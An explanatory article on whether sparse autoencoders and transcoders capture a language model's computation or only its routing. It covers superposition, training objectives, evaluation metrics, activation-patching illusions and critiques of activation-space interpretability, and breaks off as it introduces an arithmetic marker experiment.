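# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders: do they isolate a network's computation or only its routing?

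## How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few entries from a much longer learned list. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable thing, such as Korean text or a Polish surname. A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts the output of one component of the larger network from that component's input. Both are sparse dictionaries, and they are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining their internal parts. Most of the work concerns language models.

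Many of the entries a dictionary learns make sense to a human reader, but that doesn't show that the network computes with them. An entry might mark only where information goes next, or how far into a sentence a word is, while the calculation happens in parts of the network that the dictionary leaves mixed together.

### The network underneath

Current language models are transformers. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a vector of numbers for each token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out the update that each layer applies to this vector. Leaving normalisation aside, it runs:

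x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Every component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. At any depth, this sum equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. An activation is any vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position.

Attention heads move information between positions. The query-key part of a head compares the current token with itself and the tokens before it, and gives each a weight, forming the attention pattern. The value-output part determines what information moves from those positions to the current one. Suppose a model has to choose between "was" and "were" after "The keys to the cabinet". A head can use its query-key part to put weight on "keys" and its value-output part to carry over the information that the noun is plural.

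An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. A common choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the block's neurons.

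### Superposition

Neurons are units the network already has, but most are hard to use in an explanation because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to only one recognisable thing is called monosemantic.

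The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. Take an activation with two coordinates and a network that has three features to record. It can assign them three directions spread evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). At the same strength, B alone gives (−1, 1.73) and C alone gives (−1, −1.73). All three features change the first coordinate, and a value of −1 there does not distinguish B from C. Both B and C change the second coordinate. Each coordinate is therefore polysemantic, even though the three features are distinct.

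Each direction now gets its own unit, which takes the dot product of that direction with the activation and applies a ReLU. For (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the code after the ReLU is (2, 0, 0). For (−1, 1.73), they are −1, 2 and −1, so the code is (0, 2, 0). The three units separate the directions that the two coordinates mixed, and multiplying each value in the code by its direction and adding the results returns the original activation exactly.

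This works because only one feature was active. If A and B are both active at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the code is (1, 1, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are active at strength 2, they cancel to (0, 0) and the code shows none of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the same tradeoff in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. When the features were sparse, superposition allowed more compression than a linear model could achieve, but it also caused interference, which the network needs nonlinear filtering to remove.

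A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though no directions overlap. This is partly why they stopped trying to design networks with clean neurons and instead decomposed ordinary networks after training.

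### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns directions like A, B and C from data. For an activation x with n numbers it computes M values, where M is usually much larger than n, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f belongs to one latent. A latent has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it responds, and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec), which it contributes to the reconstruction in proportion. The number of latents, M, is the dictionary size. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to make this quantity small:

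‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Researchers usually hold each decoder direction at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder directions.

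Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations recorded from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They chose a simple encoder, one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, because they worried that stronger dictionary-learning algorithms might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot extract. An MLP layer can perform roughly the same computation as this encoder.

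Many papers call the learned units "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls them "latents", to distinguish them from the features that a model is hypothesised to represent. This distinction is worth keeping because it bears on the main question. A latent is any unit the dictionary has learned, while a model feature is a variable that the network's own later steps read and use, whether or not any dictionary finds it.

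### The transcoder

A transcoder changes one thing. Its input x is the vector that enters an MLP block, and its target is what the block produces:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Dunefsky and colleagues say that SAEs and transcoders differ only in their training objective. The transcoder's loss uses MLP(x) as the reconstruction target instead of x.

SAEs placed before and after an MLP block describe its input and output, but tracing how a latent before the block affects one after it still means accounting for the block's neurons and their nonlinearities. Many neurons are involved, because a single SAE latent typically corresponds to a dense combination of them. When a transcoder replaces the block, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction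 with the later latent's encoder direction. For example, if the earlier latent is active at 2 and the dot product is 0.4, it adds 0.8 to the later latent's input. The dot product is the same for every text.

The same arithmetic can connect a latent directly to the vocabulary. Without using example texts, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction of one latent in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small by the starting vector of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to European, mostly Polish, surnames.

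### Variants in current use

TopK and JumpReLU have largely replaced the plain ReLU trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' values. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the sparsity in advance. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero while leaving values above it unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Both rules separate the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how strongly they are active.

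A skip connection adds a linear term to the transcoder, so that ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) proposed it in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* so that the latents need not use capacity on the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. That part then passes through the dense matrix W_skip instead of the sparse code.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train all the transcoder's layers together and reconstruct each MLP output from the latents of its own layer and all earlier ones. A latent that would otherwise reappear in several layers can then appear once, which shortens the explanation but makes its layout differ from the network's.

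### Measures and tests

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. It measures only sparsity, so a dictionary can have a low L0 even if its latents correspond to nothing in the network.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of whatever the dictionary reconstructs. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example exactly two of the three features are active on every token, at strength 2, with each pair equally common. The activations are then (1, 1.73), (1, −1.73) and (−2, 0), with a variance of 4. The code described above has an L0 of 2 and reconstructs each activation with a squared error of 1, so its FVU is 0.25.

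McDougall and colleagues point out that FVU measures the size of errors but not their effect on the network's later layers. A few very large activations can also dominate FVU because it is a ratio of squares, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives separate "total" and "content" figures for 44 released SAEs.

KL divergence measures how much the reconstruction changes the network's output. Researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and compare the new next-token probabilities with the old ones. If the original network gives "Paris" 0.8 and all other tokens together 0.2, and the reconstruction shifts this to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. A low value shows that the replacement barely changed the output, but not which latents were responsible or whether they computed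 it the way the original network does.

KL divergence and FVU can rank methods differently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and corrected their output with a trained linear map. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. Some of a dictionary's gain in reconstruction can therefore be irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

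Ablation means setting a unit to zero, or to its average, and measuring how the output changes. For a latent, this means removing its share of the reconstruction. The basic SAE objective does not use effects on the output, so ablation tests something the SAE was not trained for. It measures how much the output depends on the unit for the chosen inputs. It does not show what kind of dependence this is, because ablating a unit that determines which position a head copies from can do as much damage as ablating one that adds two digits. A small effect is also ambiguous, since another unit may carry the same information.

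A replacement model is the network with its MLP blocks swapped for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer language model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents. They tested it on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and its most likely next token matched the original's on half of them. To study a single prompt, they use a local version that adds the reconstruction errors back in and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Its outputs match the original's exactly, but because the errors are added back, the match is no evidence that the two models work alike.

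An attribution graph maps that local version on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. Each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another, and the edges into a latent add up to its input. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote each word's initial, and from those latents to others that promote "DAG".

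The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to shape the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. An attribution graph shows what content moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it from those positions. It also omits latents that other latents suppressed, and it doesn't show where the errors came from.

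### Origins and the dictionaries in use

Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic both applied SAEs to language models in 2023. Templeton and colleagues scaled the method to a frontier model in 2024. Researchers had mentioned transcoders in passing in 2023 and early 2024, and Paulo and colleagues credit Dunefsky and colleagues with the first rigorous evaluation of them, on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues applied cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

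Training dictionaries for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use released ones. The broadest set is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says the set has more than a trillion trained parameters in total. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer, with and without skip connections for the transcoders, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. Dictionary sizes range from about 16,000 to a million latents, and target L0 values range from 10 to 150. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60 for finding latents connected to a behaviour.

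*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for all layers of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100. It focuses on base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds SAEs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, and Llama Scope provides them for Llama 3.1 8B. Open transcoders are also available for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 of them.

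Reconstruction figures from different suites may not be directly comparable, because the suites filter activations differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen-Scope filters out activations with a large norm without giving the exact threshold.

### What the objective leaves open

In the two-dimensional example with two features active on every token, latents along A, B and C gave an L0 of 2 and an FVU of 0.25. A dictionary with latents along the three activations themselves would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single latent, so L0 would fall to 1 and FVU to 0. Training would favour this dictionary, but its latents represent the pairs "A with B", "A with C" and "B with C". A later layer that reads along direction A gets a positive number exactly when A is present, and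 no latent in this dictionary corresponds to the variable that layer uses. SAEs learn such spurious combinations in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list whether they also do so on real models as an open problem.

A transcoder is trained to reproduce the result of a computation, but its loss, like a sparse autoencoder's, measures only how closely its output matches the target. Ameisen and colleagues write that even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the original, and might fail on unfamiliar inputs. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they leaned towards the former because similar features recur in different models.

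Researchers train a dictionary to reconstruct an activation or to predict an output. Neither objective includes the steps the network takes, so the latents may represent the variables and operations in those steps, or they may mark where information goes and what position it holds while the calculation happens elsewhere.

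## What would make a latent a unit of computation

Saying that a latent responds to Polish surnames takes different evidence from saying that the network uses it to process them. Papers on sparse dictionaries often run together five claims about a latent:

1. It is readable. A person can describe what it responds to.
2. It correlates with a variable. Its activity follows the variable across all inputs.
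3. It has an effect. Changing it changes the output.
4. It carries a step. The network itself sets this value on ordinary inputs, and later parts use it to produce the answer.
5. It belongs to the only correct way of dividing up the activity.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. A latent that carries a step is a unit of computation, even if other ways of dividing the activity are equally good.

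### Readable and correlated latents

To test whether a latent is readable, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common. The answer rests on a few extreme examples from one body of text. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues examined single neurons of BERT, an early language model, and found that a neuron's strongest examples could suggest conflicting meanings in different datasets. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov, Lange and colleagues attribute the conflict to subtle polysemanticity.

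A test for correlation needs labels for the variable and a count over all inputs. Suppose 1,000 tokens in a sample of 100,000 are Korean. A latent is active on 500 of them and on 1,500 other tokens, and its strongest examples are all Korean. From those examples, a reader would call it a Korean latent, but it is inactive on half the Korean tokens, and three quarters of the tokens it is active on are not Korean.

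Researchers also use probes, small classifiers trained to predict a variable from an activation. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists probes' reliance on correlation among their limitations.

Information can be present in an activation without affecting anything downstream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP block and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The matrix that writes the neurons' values into the stream therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, where changes to those values add nothing to the stream. A direction in this space can track a variable perfectly without affecting the output.

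Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced the main steps in 2023. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that marks which name, the first or the second, later heads should not attend to. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal in their queries, attend to the other name and copy it. In the neuron activations of the layer 8 MLP, the value along one direction in the null space differed clearly between prompts that put Mary first and prompts that put John first. Swapping this value between the two kinds of prompt had no effect on the answer.

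### An effect through a dormant pathway

Such a swap is called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of an activation with its value from a second input, and checks whether the output follows the second input. To patch along a single direction v of length one, the researcher computes

a_new = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

where a is the original activation and a′ is the one from the second input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn a v whose patch has the desired effect on the output.

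A successful patch shows that the direction has an effect, but the effect may run through a pathway that the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues' smallest example has three hidden neurons. An input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x). The output is −2 times the second value plus the third, so it always equals x. The third neuron carries x to the output. The first also equals x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input.

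The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 leaves out the working neuron. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Patching along this direction from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (3, −2, 1), and the output becomes −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The first neuron differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to set the second neuron to −2, a value no input produces. Patching either of these two neurons alone leaves the output at 1.

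The same thing happened in GPT-2 small when DAS searched the layer 8 MLP for the position signal. The table shows how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original preference. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP neurons | Residual stream after layer 8 |
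|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. Patching all the neurons at once even strengthens the original preference slightly. The residual stream behaves differently: the effect survives both checks. (For the residual stream, the null space is that of the query matrices of the heads that copy the name.)

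Makelov and colleagues found a more pronounced version of this with facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they learned a direction that changed the model's answer when patched. The effect vanished when they removed the direction's null-space part, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. On the name task, they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect cannot have depended on anything the MLP had learned.

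They expect such pathways to be common. Suppose an early component sends a signal through the residual stream to a late one, and an unused MLP block lies between them. The block receives the signal too, so some direction among its neurons will correlate with the signal. The block can also write to nearly any direction in the stream, so some other direction among its neurons could reproduce the signal. A patch along the sum of these two directions then has the intended effect, although the block takes no part in the task.

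### The dispute over the null-space test

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", though Geiger is an author of both papers. They apply the null-space test to the working neuron in the three-neuron example. Patching it moves the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 when the null-space part of the patch is removed, so by this test the working neuron would be an illusion. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the direction through the idle neuron, so the test ranks that direction above the working neuron. If the remaining parts are rescaled to length one, both patches give 5 and the test can't distinguish them.

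They argue that activations vary with the input in whatever directions the earlier weights produce, and that this variation need not avoid the later weights' null space, so a faithful direction will usually overlap with it. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. The MLP direction reversed the model's preference on at most 4.2% of prompts, whereas the model gets about 91% of them right, and they would interpret such a low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several heads write the position signal and several others read it, so they would not expect a direction in one component at one token to reverse many answers.

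Losing an effect when the null-space part is removed is therefore a warning sign, but it isn't conclusive. The two directions in the toy network differ in what happens when the network runs normally. The third neuron takes the values 1 and 5, while the second stays at 0.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that does not depend on null spaces. They compare the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which copies what the network computed there without learning anything. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole activation shifts the log odds of the answer by 2 and patching one direction shifts them by 6, the rest of the activation must shift them by about −4. A direction's effect can therefore be larger than the whole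 activation's because the remaining parts push the other way, and the larger effect doesn't mean that the direction has isolated the concept more cleanly.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss found a direction for the sentiment of a film review in the last state before the output. Patching that direction had 3.0 times the effect of patching the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, to target the size of the network's own effect, the result came close to that size in fourteen models. At earlier layers, cross-entropy DAS produced effects even where patching the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly by changing where later heads attended.

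SAE latents are less prone to this problem than DAS directions, because the basic SAE loss does not measure effects on the output. But a researcher who tries thousands of latents and reports those with the largest effects is still selecting for effect. Steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation, can also move the activation to values that no input produces.

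### Evidence that a latent carries a step

The evidence is stronger for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small, a variable that the network sets and that identified later components use. Makelov and colleagues found the heads in layers 7 and 8 that write to it, and checked that their contributions differ strongly with the order of the names. They patched at a point that every earlier contribution has to pass through, so no skip connection could carry the signal around the patch. They also computed a similar direction without DAS, from the gradient of the later heads' attention scores, and patching along it had much the same effect.

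This direction is used for routing because it determines which name the later heads attend to. The value-output parts of those heads then copy that name. A latent along this direction would be a unit of computation, but it would not show how the model represents or copies "Mary".

For most latents, nobody has traced both what produces them and what uses them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that identifying a feature in activation space does not directly reveal which weights create, consume or transform it. For a transcoder, which replaces a whole MLP block, the corresponding requirement is mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the transcoder reaches the right output by the same steps as the block.

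A latent can carry a step of the computation even if the description it belongs to isn't the only correct one. Wu and colleagues give the example of the function x − x + x, which returns its input. One can accurately describe it as keeping the first x while the other two terms cancel, or as keeping the last x while the first two cancel. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the plainest version of the claim that only one description is correct. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a linear direction in activation space with a specific function in the model, and any mechanism can be usefully decomposed into such directions.

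Researchers test whether a description is unique by looking for another that does as well. Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that each SAE architecture builds in assumptions about the geometry of the data, so switching architecture can reveal new concepts or hide existing ones. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* tries to narrow the choice by requiring true features to be atomic, which an SAE's loss does not require. Under this requirement, a combination of two feature directions does not count as a true feature, even if its effect on the output is understandable.

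### Features of the activations and features of the model

The tests above examine what a given latent does. Apollo Research's post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, January 2025) argues that training on activations is likely to produce the wrong latents in the first place. It criticizes methods that explain the inputs and outputs of a network's layers in isolation, including SAEs, the study of individual neurons, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Chughtai and Bushnaq say these methods tend to find features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of an activation space, instead of model features.

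The argument has four steps:

- An SAE learns from the activations at one layer, and the weights of later layers play no part in its loss.
- Many dictionaries can describe the same activations, so training needs a rule for choosing between them. For an SAE the rule is sparsity at a given reconstruction error.
- Which variables are model features depends on what later layers read. Two networks could have identical activations at one layer and read different variables from them.
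- An SAE would receive the same training data from both networks and learn the same dictionary, which could match the model features of at most one of them.

Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that a sparse dictionary finds the model's features only when the network happens to use the sparsest description. They present this as likely rather than proven, and support it with four cases.

A latent can reflect structure in the data that the network does not use. Suppose every data point lies on a complicated curve in a plane, and an MLP rotates the plane by 90 degrees, turning (x, y) into (−y, x). The MLP applies the same rotation to every point, and its weights contain no information about the curve. An SAE trained on these points can still use fewer active latents per point by giving each stretch of the curve its own latent. These latents would be readable and would correlate perfectly with position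 along the curve. Changing one would also change the output, because a rotation passes on a change in any direction. Checking for an effect on the output therefore can't reveal that the MLP ignores the curve. Testing a point away from the curve could reveal this, because the MLP would rotate the point correctly but the SAE would reconstruct it badly.

A transcoder trained on the same MLP could learn the same stretches, reading each one before the rotation and writing it afterwards. Chughtai and Bushnaq think transcoders are a step in the right direction because they use information from more than one place in the network, but agree that standard transcoders share this problem.

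In another case the network does use the curve, but the dictionary divides it in the wrong places. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week lie around a circle. Suppose a later layer's output depends on whether the day is on the weekend, and a dictionary has divided the circle into Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday to Thursday, and Friday to Sunday. Each latent has a clear description, but none matches the variable that the later layer uses. The third correlates with the weekend but is also active on Fridays. Smaller segments would not solve the problem, because they would split the weekend across several latents.

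### Colour and shape

A dictionary can also merge variables that the network keeps separate, as the latents for pairs did in the earlier two-dimensional example. Suppose a network represents a red square by adding perpendicular directions for "red" and "square", and one later unit reads the colour while another reads the shape. With two colours and two shapes, a factored dictionary has latents for red, blue, square and circle. A merged dictionary has a latent for each of the four combinations, such as red square, so its L0 is 1 instead of 2. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, but the merged one has no latent for "red".

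The preference changes when several elements are active at once. Let there be n colours and n shapes, with k of each present in every input. The factored dictionary has 2n latents, of which 2k are active. The merged one has n² latents, one for each pair, and k² are active:

| k | L0, merged (k²) | L0, factored (2k) | Sparser dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | merged |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | neither |
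| 3 | 9 | 6 | factored |

An ordinary encoder activates all k² merged latents whose colour and shape are both present, because it gives each of them the same input. In principle k would be enough, since each colour could be paired with a single shape.

When a reader pointed out that SAEs do not only find merged features, Chughtai and Bushnaq replied with the case of k = 3. With nine colours and nine shapes, an SAE can use either 81 merged latents with an L0 of 9 or 18 factored latents with an L0 of 6, and a well-tuned SAE will learn the 18. They add that these may still not be the right ones, because the network might use the 81 combinations if those suited its later computations better. Replacing the unit that reads colour with one that responds only to red squares would leave the activations, and therefore the SAE, unchanged.

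Whether training favours merging or factoring also depends on how it measures sparsity. When k = 3, every element has strength 1 and decoder directions have length one, the six factored latents each have a value of 1, for a total of 6. The nine merged latents each have a value of 0.47, for a total of about 4.2. A penalty on the sum of the latents' values therefore favours merging, although L0 favours factoring. The penalty favours merging for every k, since the merged total is 1.41k and the factored total is 2k. Like L0, it doesn't depend on what later layers read.

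*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported that merging occurs in a network with two hidden dimensions. The author later conceded that the real features in one of the datasets were not the ones the post had assumed, so the SAE had not merged anything there. Even in a network that small, deciding what counts as a single feature took some care.

### Ten neurons, one direction

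The fourth case is a network that approximates x² with ten neurons. The neurons can compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), with an output weight of 1 for the first and 2 for each of the others. The output is then exact at every whole number from 0 to 10. At x = 3, the first three neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1 and the rest are 0, so the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

Later layers receive only this weighted sum, so a change to the ten neuron values can affect those layers only if it has a component along the direction (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Changes in the nine directions at right angles to it leave the sum the same. For example, increasing the first neuron's value by 2 adds 2 to the sum, and decreasing the second's by 1 subtracts 2.

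An SAE trained on the neuron values has to reconstruct all ten directions, including the nine that don't affect the output. If x takes each whole number from 0 to 10 equally often, those nine hold about 34% of the variance. A dictionary with a single latent along the remaining direction would preserve x² exactly and still have an FVU of 0.34. Further latents lower the FVU by recording which neurons are on. A person could interpret those latents as ranges of x, but they describe how this network builds a curve out of straight pieces, and no later layer receives that information.

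### Objections and replies

Readers of the post objected that the cases suggest, but do not show, that the approach fails. They argued that decomposing each layer separately might still be a large step in the right direction, and could be corrected later. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they have no conclusive argument, and said this is why the title contains "may be". One reader thought the colour-and-shape case less serious than it looks, because a researcher could notice that the space splits into two factors without examining later layers. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that a split in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

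Another suggestion was to steer with each feature or remove it, and keep only the features that have the expected effect. One objection was that researchers do not know the ideal effect in advance. A direction close to a true model feature will also behave much like it, so passing the test is some evidence that a direction matters, but does not show that it is the true feature.

Some critics valued the dictionaries for a different reason. If an SAE finds "red square" where the network uses "red" and "square", the researcher still learns that the network represents both concepts, and several levels of description can be useful. The researcher can also recover the influence of "red" by adding up the influences of all the latents that include it. That sum includes one connection per shape, so a hundred shapes require a hundred connections.

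Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would apply to plain neurons, which describe the activations without any reconstruction error and can be combined to give every model feature. They wrote that piecing the model's features together from its later computations is the whole job of a decomposition, so a critic who needs that information concedes their point. The critic replied that knowing the concepts but not their arrangement is far better than knowing neither. This seems right as a defence of SAEs as a reading aid, but it leaves open whether the latents are units of computation.

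For x², one reader proposed running PCA on the gradients instead of the activations, which recovers the direction that matters. The gradient of the output with respect to the ten neurons is (1, 2, 2, …, 2) on every input. If later layers apply some function F to x², the gradient is F′(x²) times the same vector, so its direction does not change. The method works because gradients contain information about later layers. Chughtai and Bushnaq had already excluded methods that combine activations and gradients from their criticism, along with transcoders and SAEs trained for their effect on the output. They doubt that the current versions of those methods solve every case, and in the group's limited experience, training for sparse gradient-based attributions was brittle.

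### Different circuits, different bases

Even a method that took later layers into account could still fail to find a single correct dictionary, because different circuits in those layers may use different ones. Bushnaq made this point in a later post with an imagined language model that has directions for a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace of its activations. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same subspace. Both the animals and the attributes are features of the model, because some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies.

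No dictionary can have all of them as latents with the right values. Take B = (−0.5, 0.87), one of the three overlapping directions from the earlier two-dimensional example, and suppose one later unit reads along B while another reads the second coordinate. When B is active at strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73), which can be written as 2 times B or as −1 times the first coordinate direction plus 1.73 times the second. A dictionary that used both descriptions would produce twice the activation. Halving all the values would correct the total, but the latent for B would then have the value 1, while the unit that reads B receives 2.

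The choice of what latents represent makes some circuits simple and others complicated. A circuit that reads an animal's size has a thousand small connections if each latent represents an animal, and a circuit that stores a fact about elephants has fifty connections if each latent represents an attribute.

Several readers objected that the attributes are the real units in this model, because it cannot represent an elephant apart from an elephant's attributes. Bushnaq replied that some combinations of attributes are special because circuits read exactly those directions. A graph of attributes alone would hide such circuits, for the same reason that a graph of neurons does. Another reader imagined fine-tuning the model on new facts. The old and new circuits might then use slightly different lists of attributes, while a tool labelled both "elephant". Bushnaq agreed that this would be a bad tool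 and said it should show two related variables instead.

The animal model is a thought experiment, and Bushnaq only guesses that real networks resemble it. He thinks they might because a language model seems to consist of many circuits with little need to share a basis. He suggests first decomposing the weights to find the circuits, then inferring the features from the directions those circuits read and write. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes this approach, searching for small sets of parameter components that are enough to compute the network's output on a given input.

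## Routing against execution in networks that do arithmetic

Arithmetic tasks are useful for testing a dictionary because a researcher can use a rule to work out the correct answer and every intermediate value in advance. For example, a sequence of 32 tokens might contain four marker tokens, each directly before a number. The marked numbers are 3, 5, 7 and 2, and the other 24 tokens are distractors. The network has to add the marked numbers modulo 8, keeping only the remainder after division by 8. The sum is 17, so the answer is 1.

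Routing selects where information comes from and where it goes. Here it means finding the four marked numbers and bringing them to the position where the network gives its answer. Execution transforms the selected information into the answer, in this case by adding 3, 5, 7 and 2 modulo 8 to get 1. Either can fail without the other. If the network misses the 7 but adds correctly, it answers 10 mod 8, which is 2. It could also find all four numbers but be unable to add them, and then it will make errors that no missing number explains.

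Bookkeeping latents track a count, a position or similar context instead of the numbers themselves. For example, one might rise with the number of markers so far. The network might use such a latent to find the numbers, or not use it at all.

### Xu's marker experiment

In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on this task, with one to six markers per sequence and a modulus of 8 or 16. The main models had several attention layers but no MLP blocks, and their activations had 128 dimensions. Each layer had four weight matrices (for queries, keys, values and outputs), each with 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. Xu trained models from 20 random starting points and saved the weights every 100 steps.

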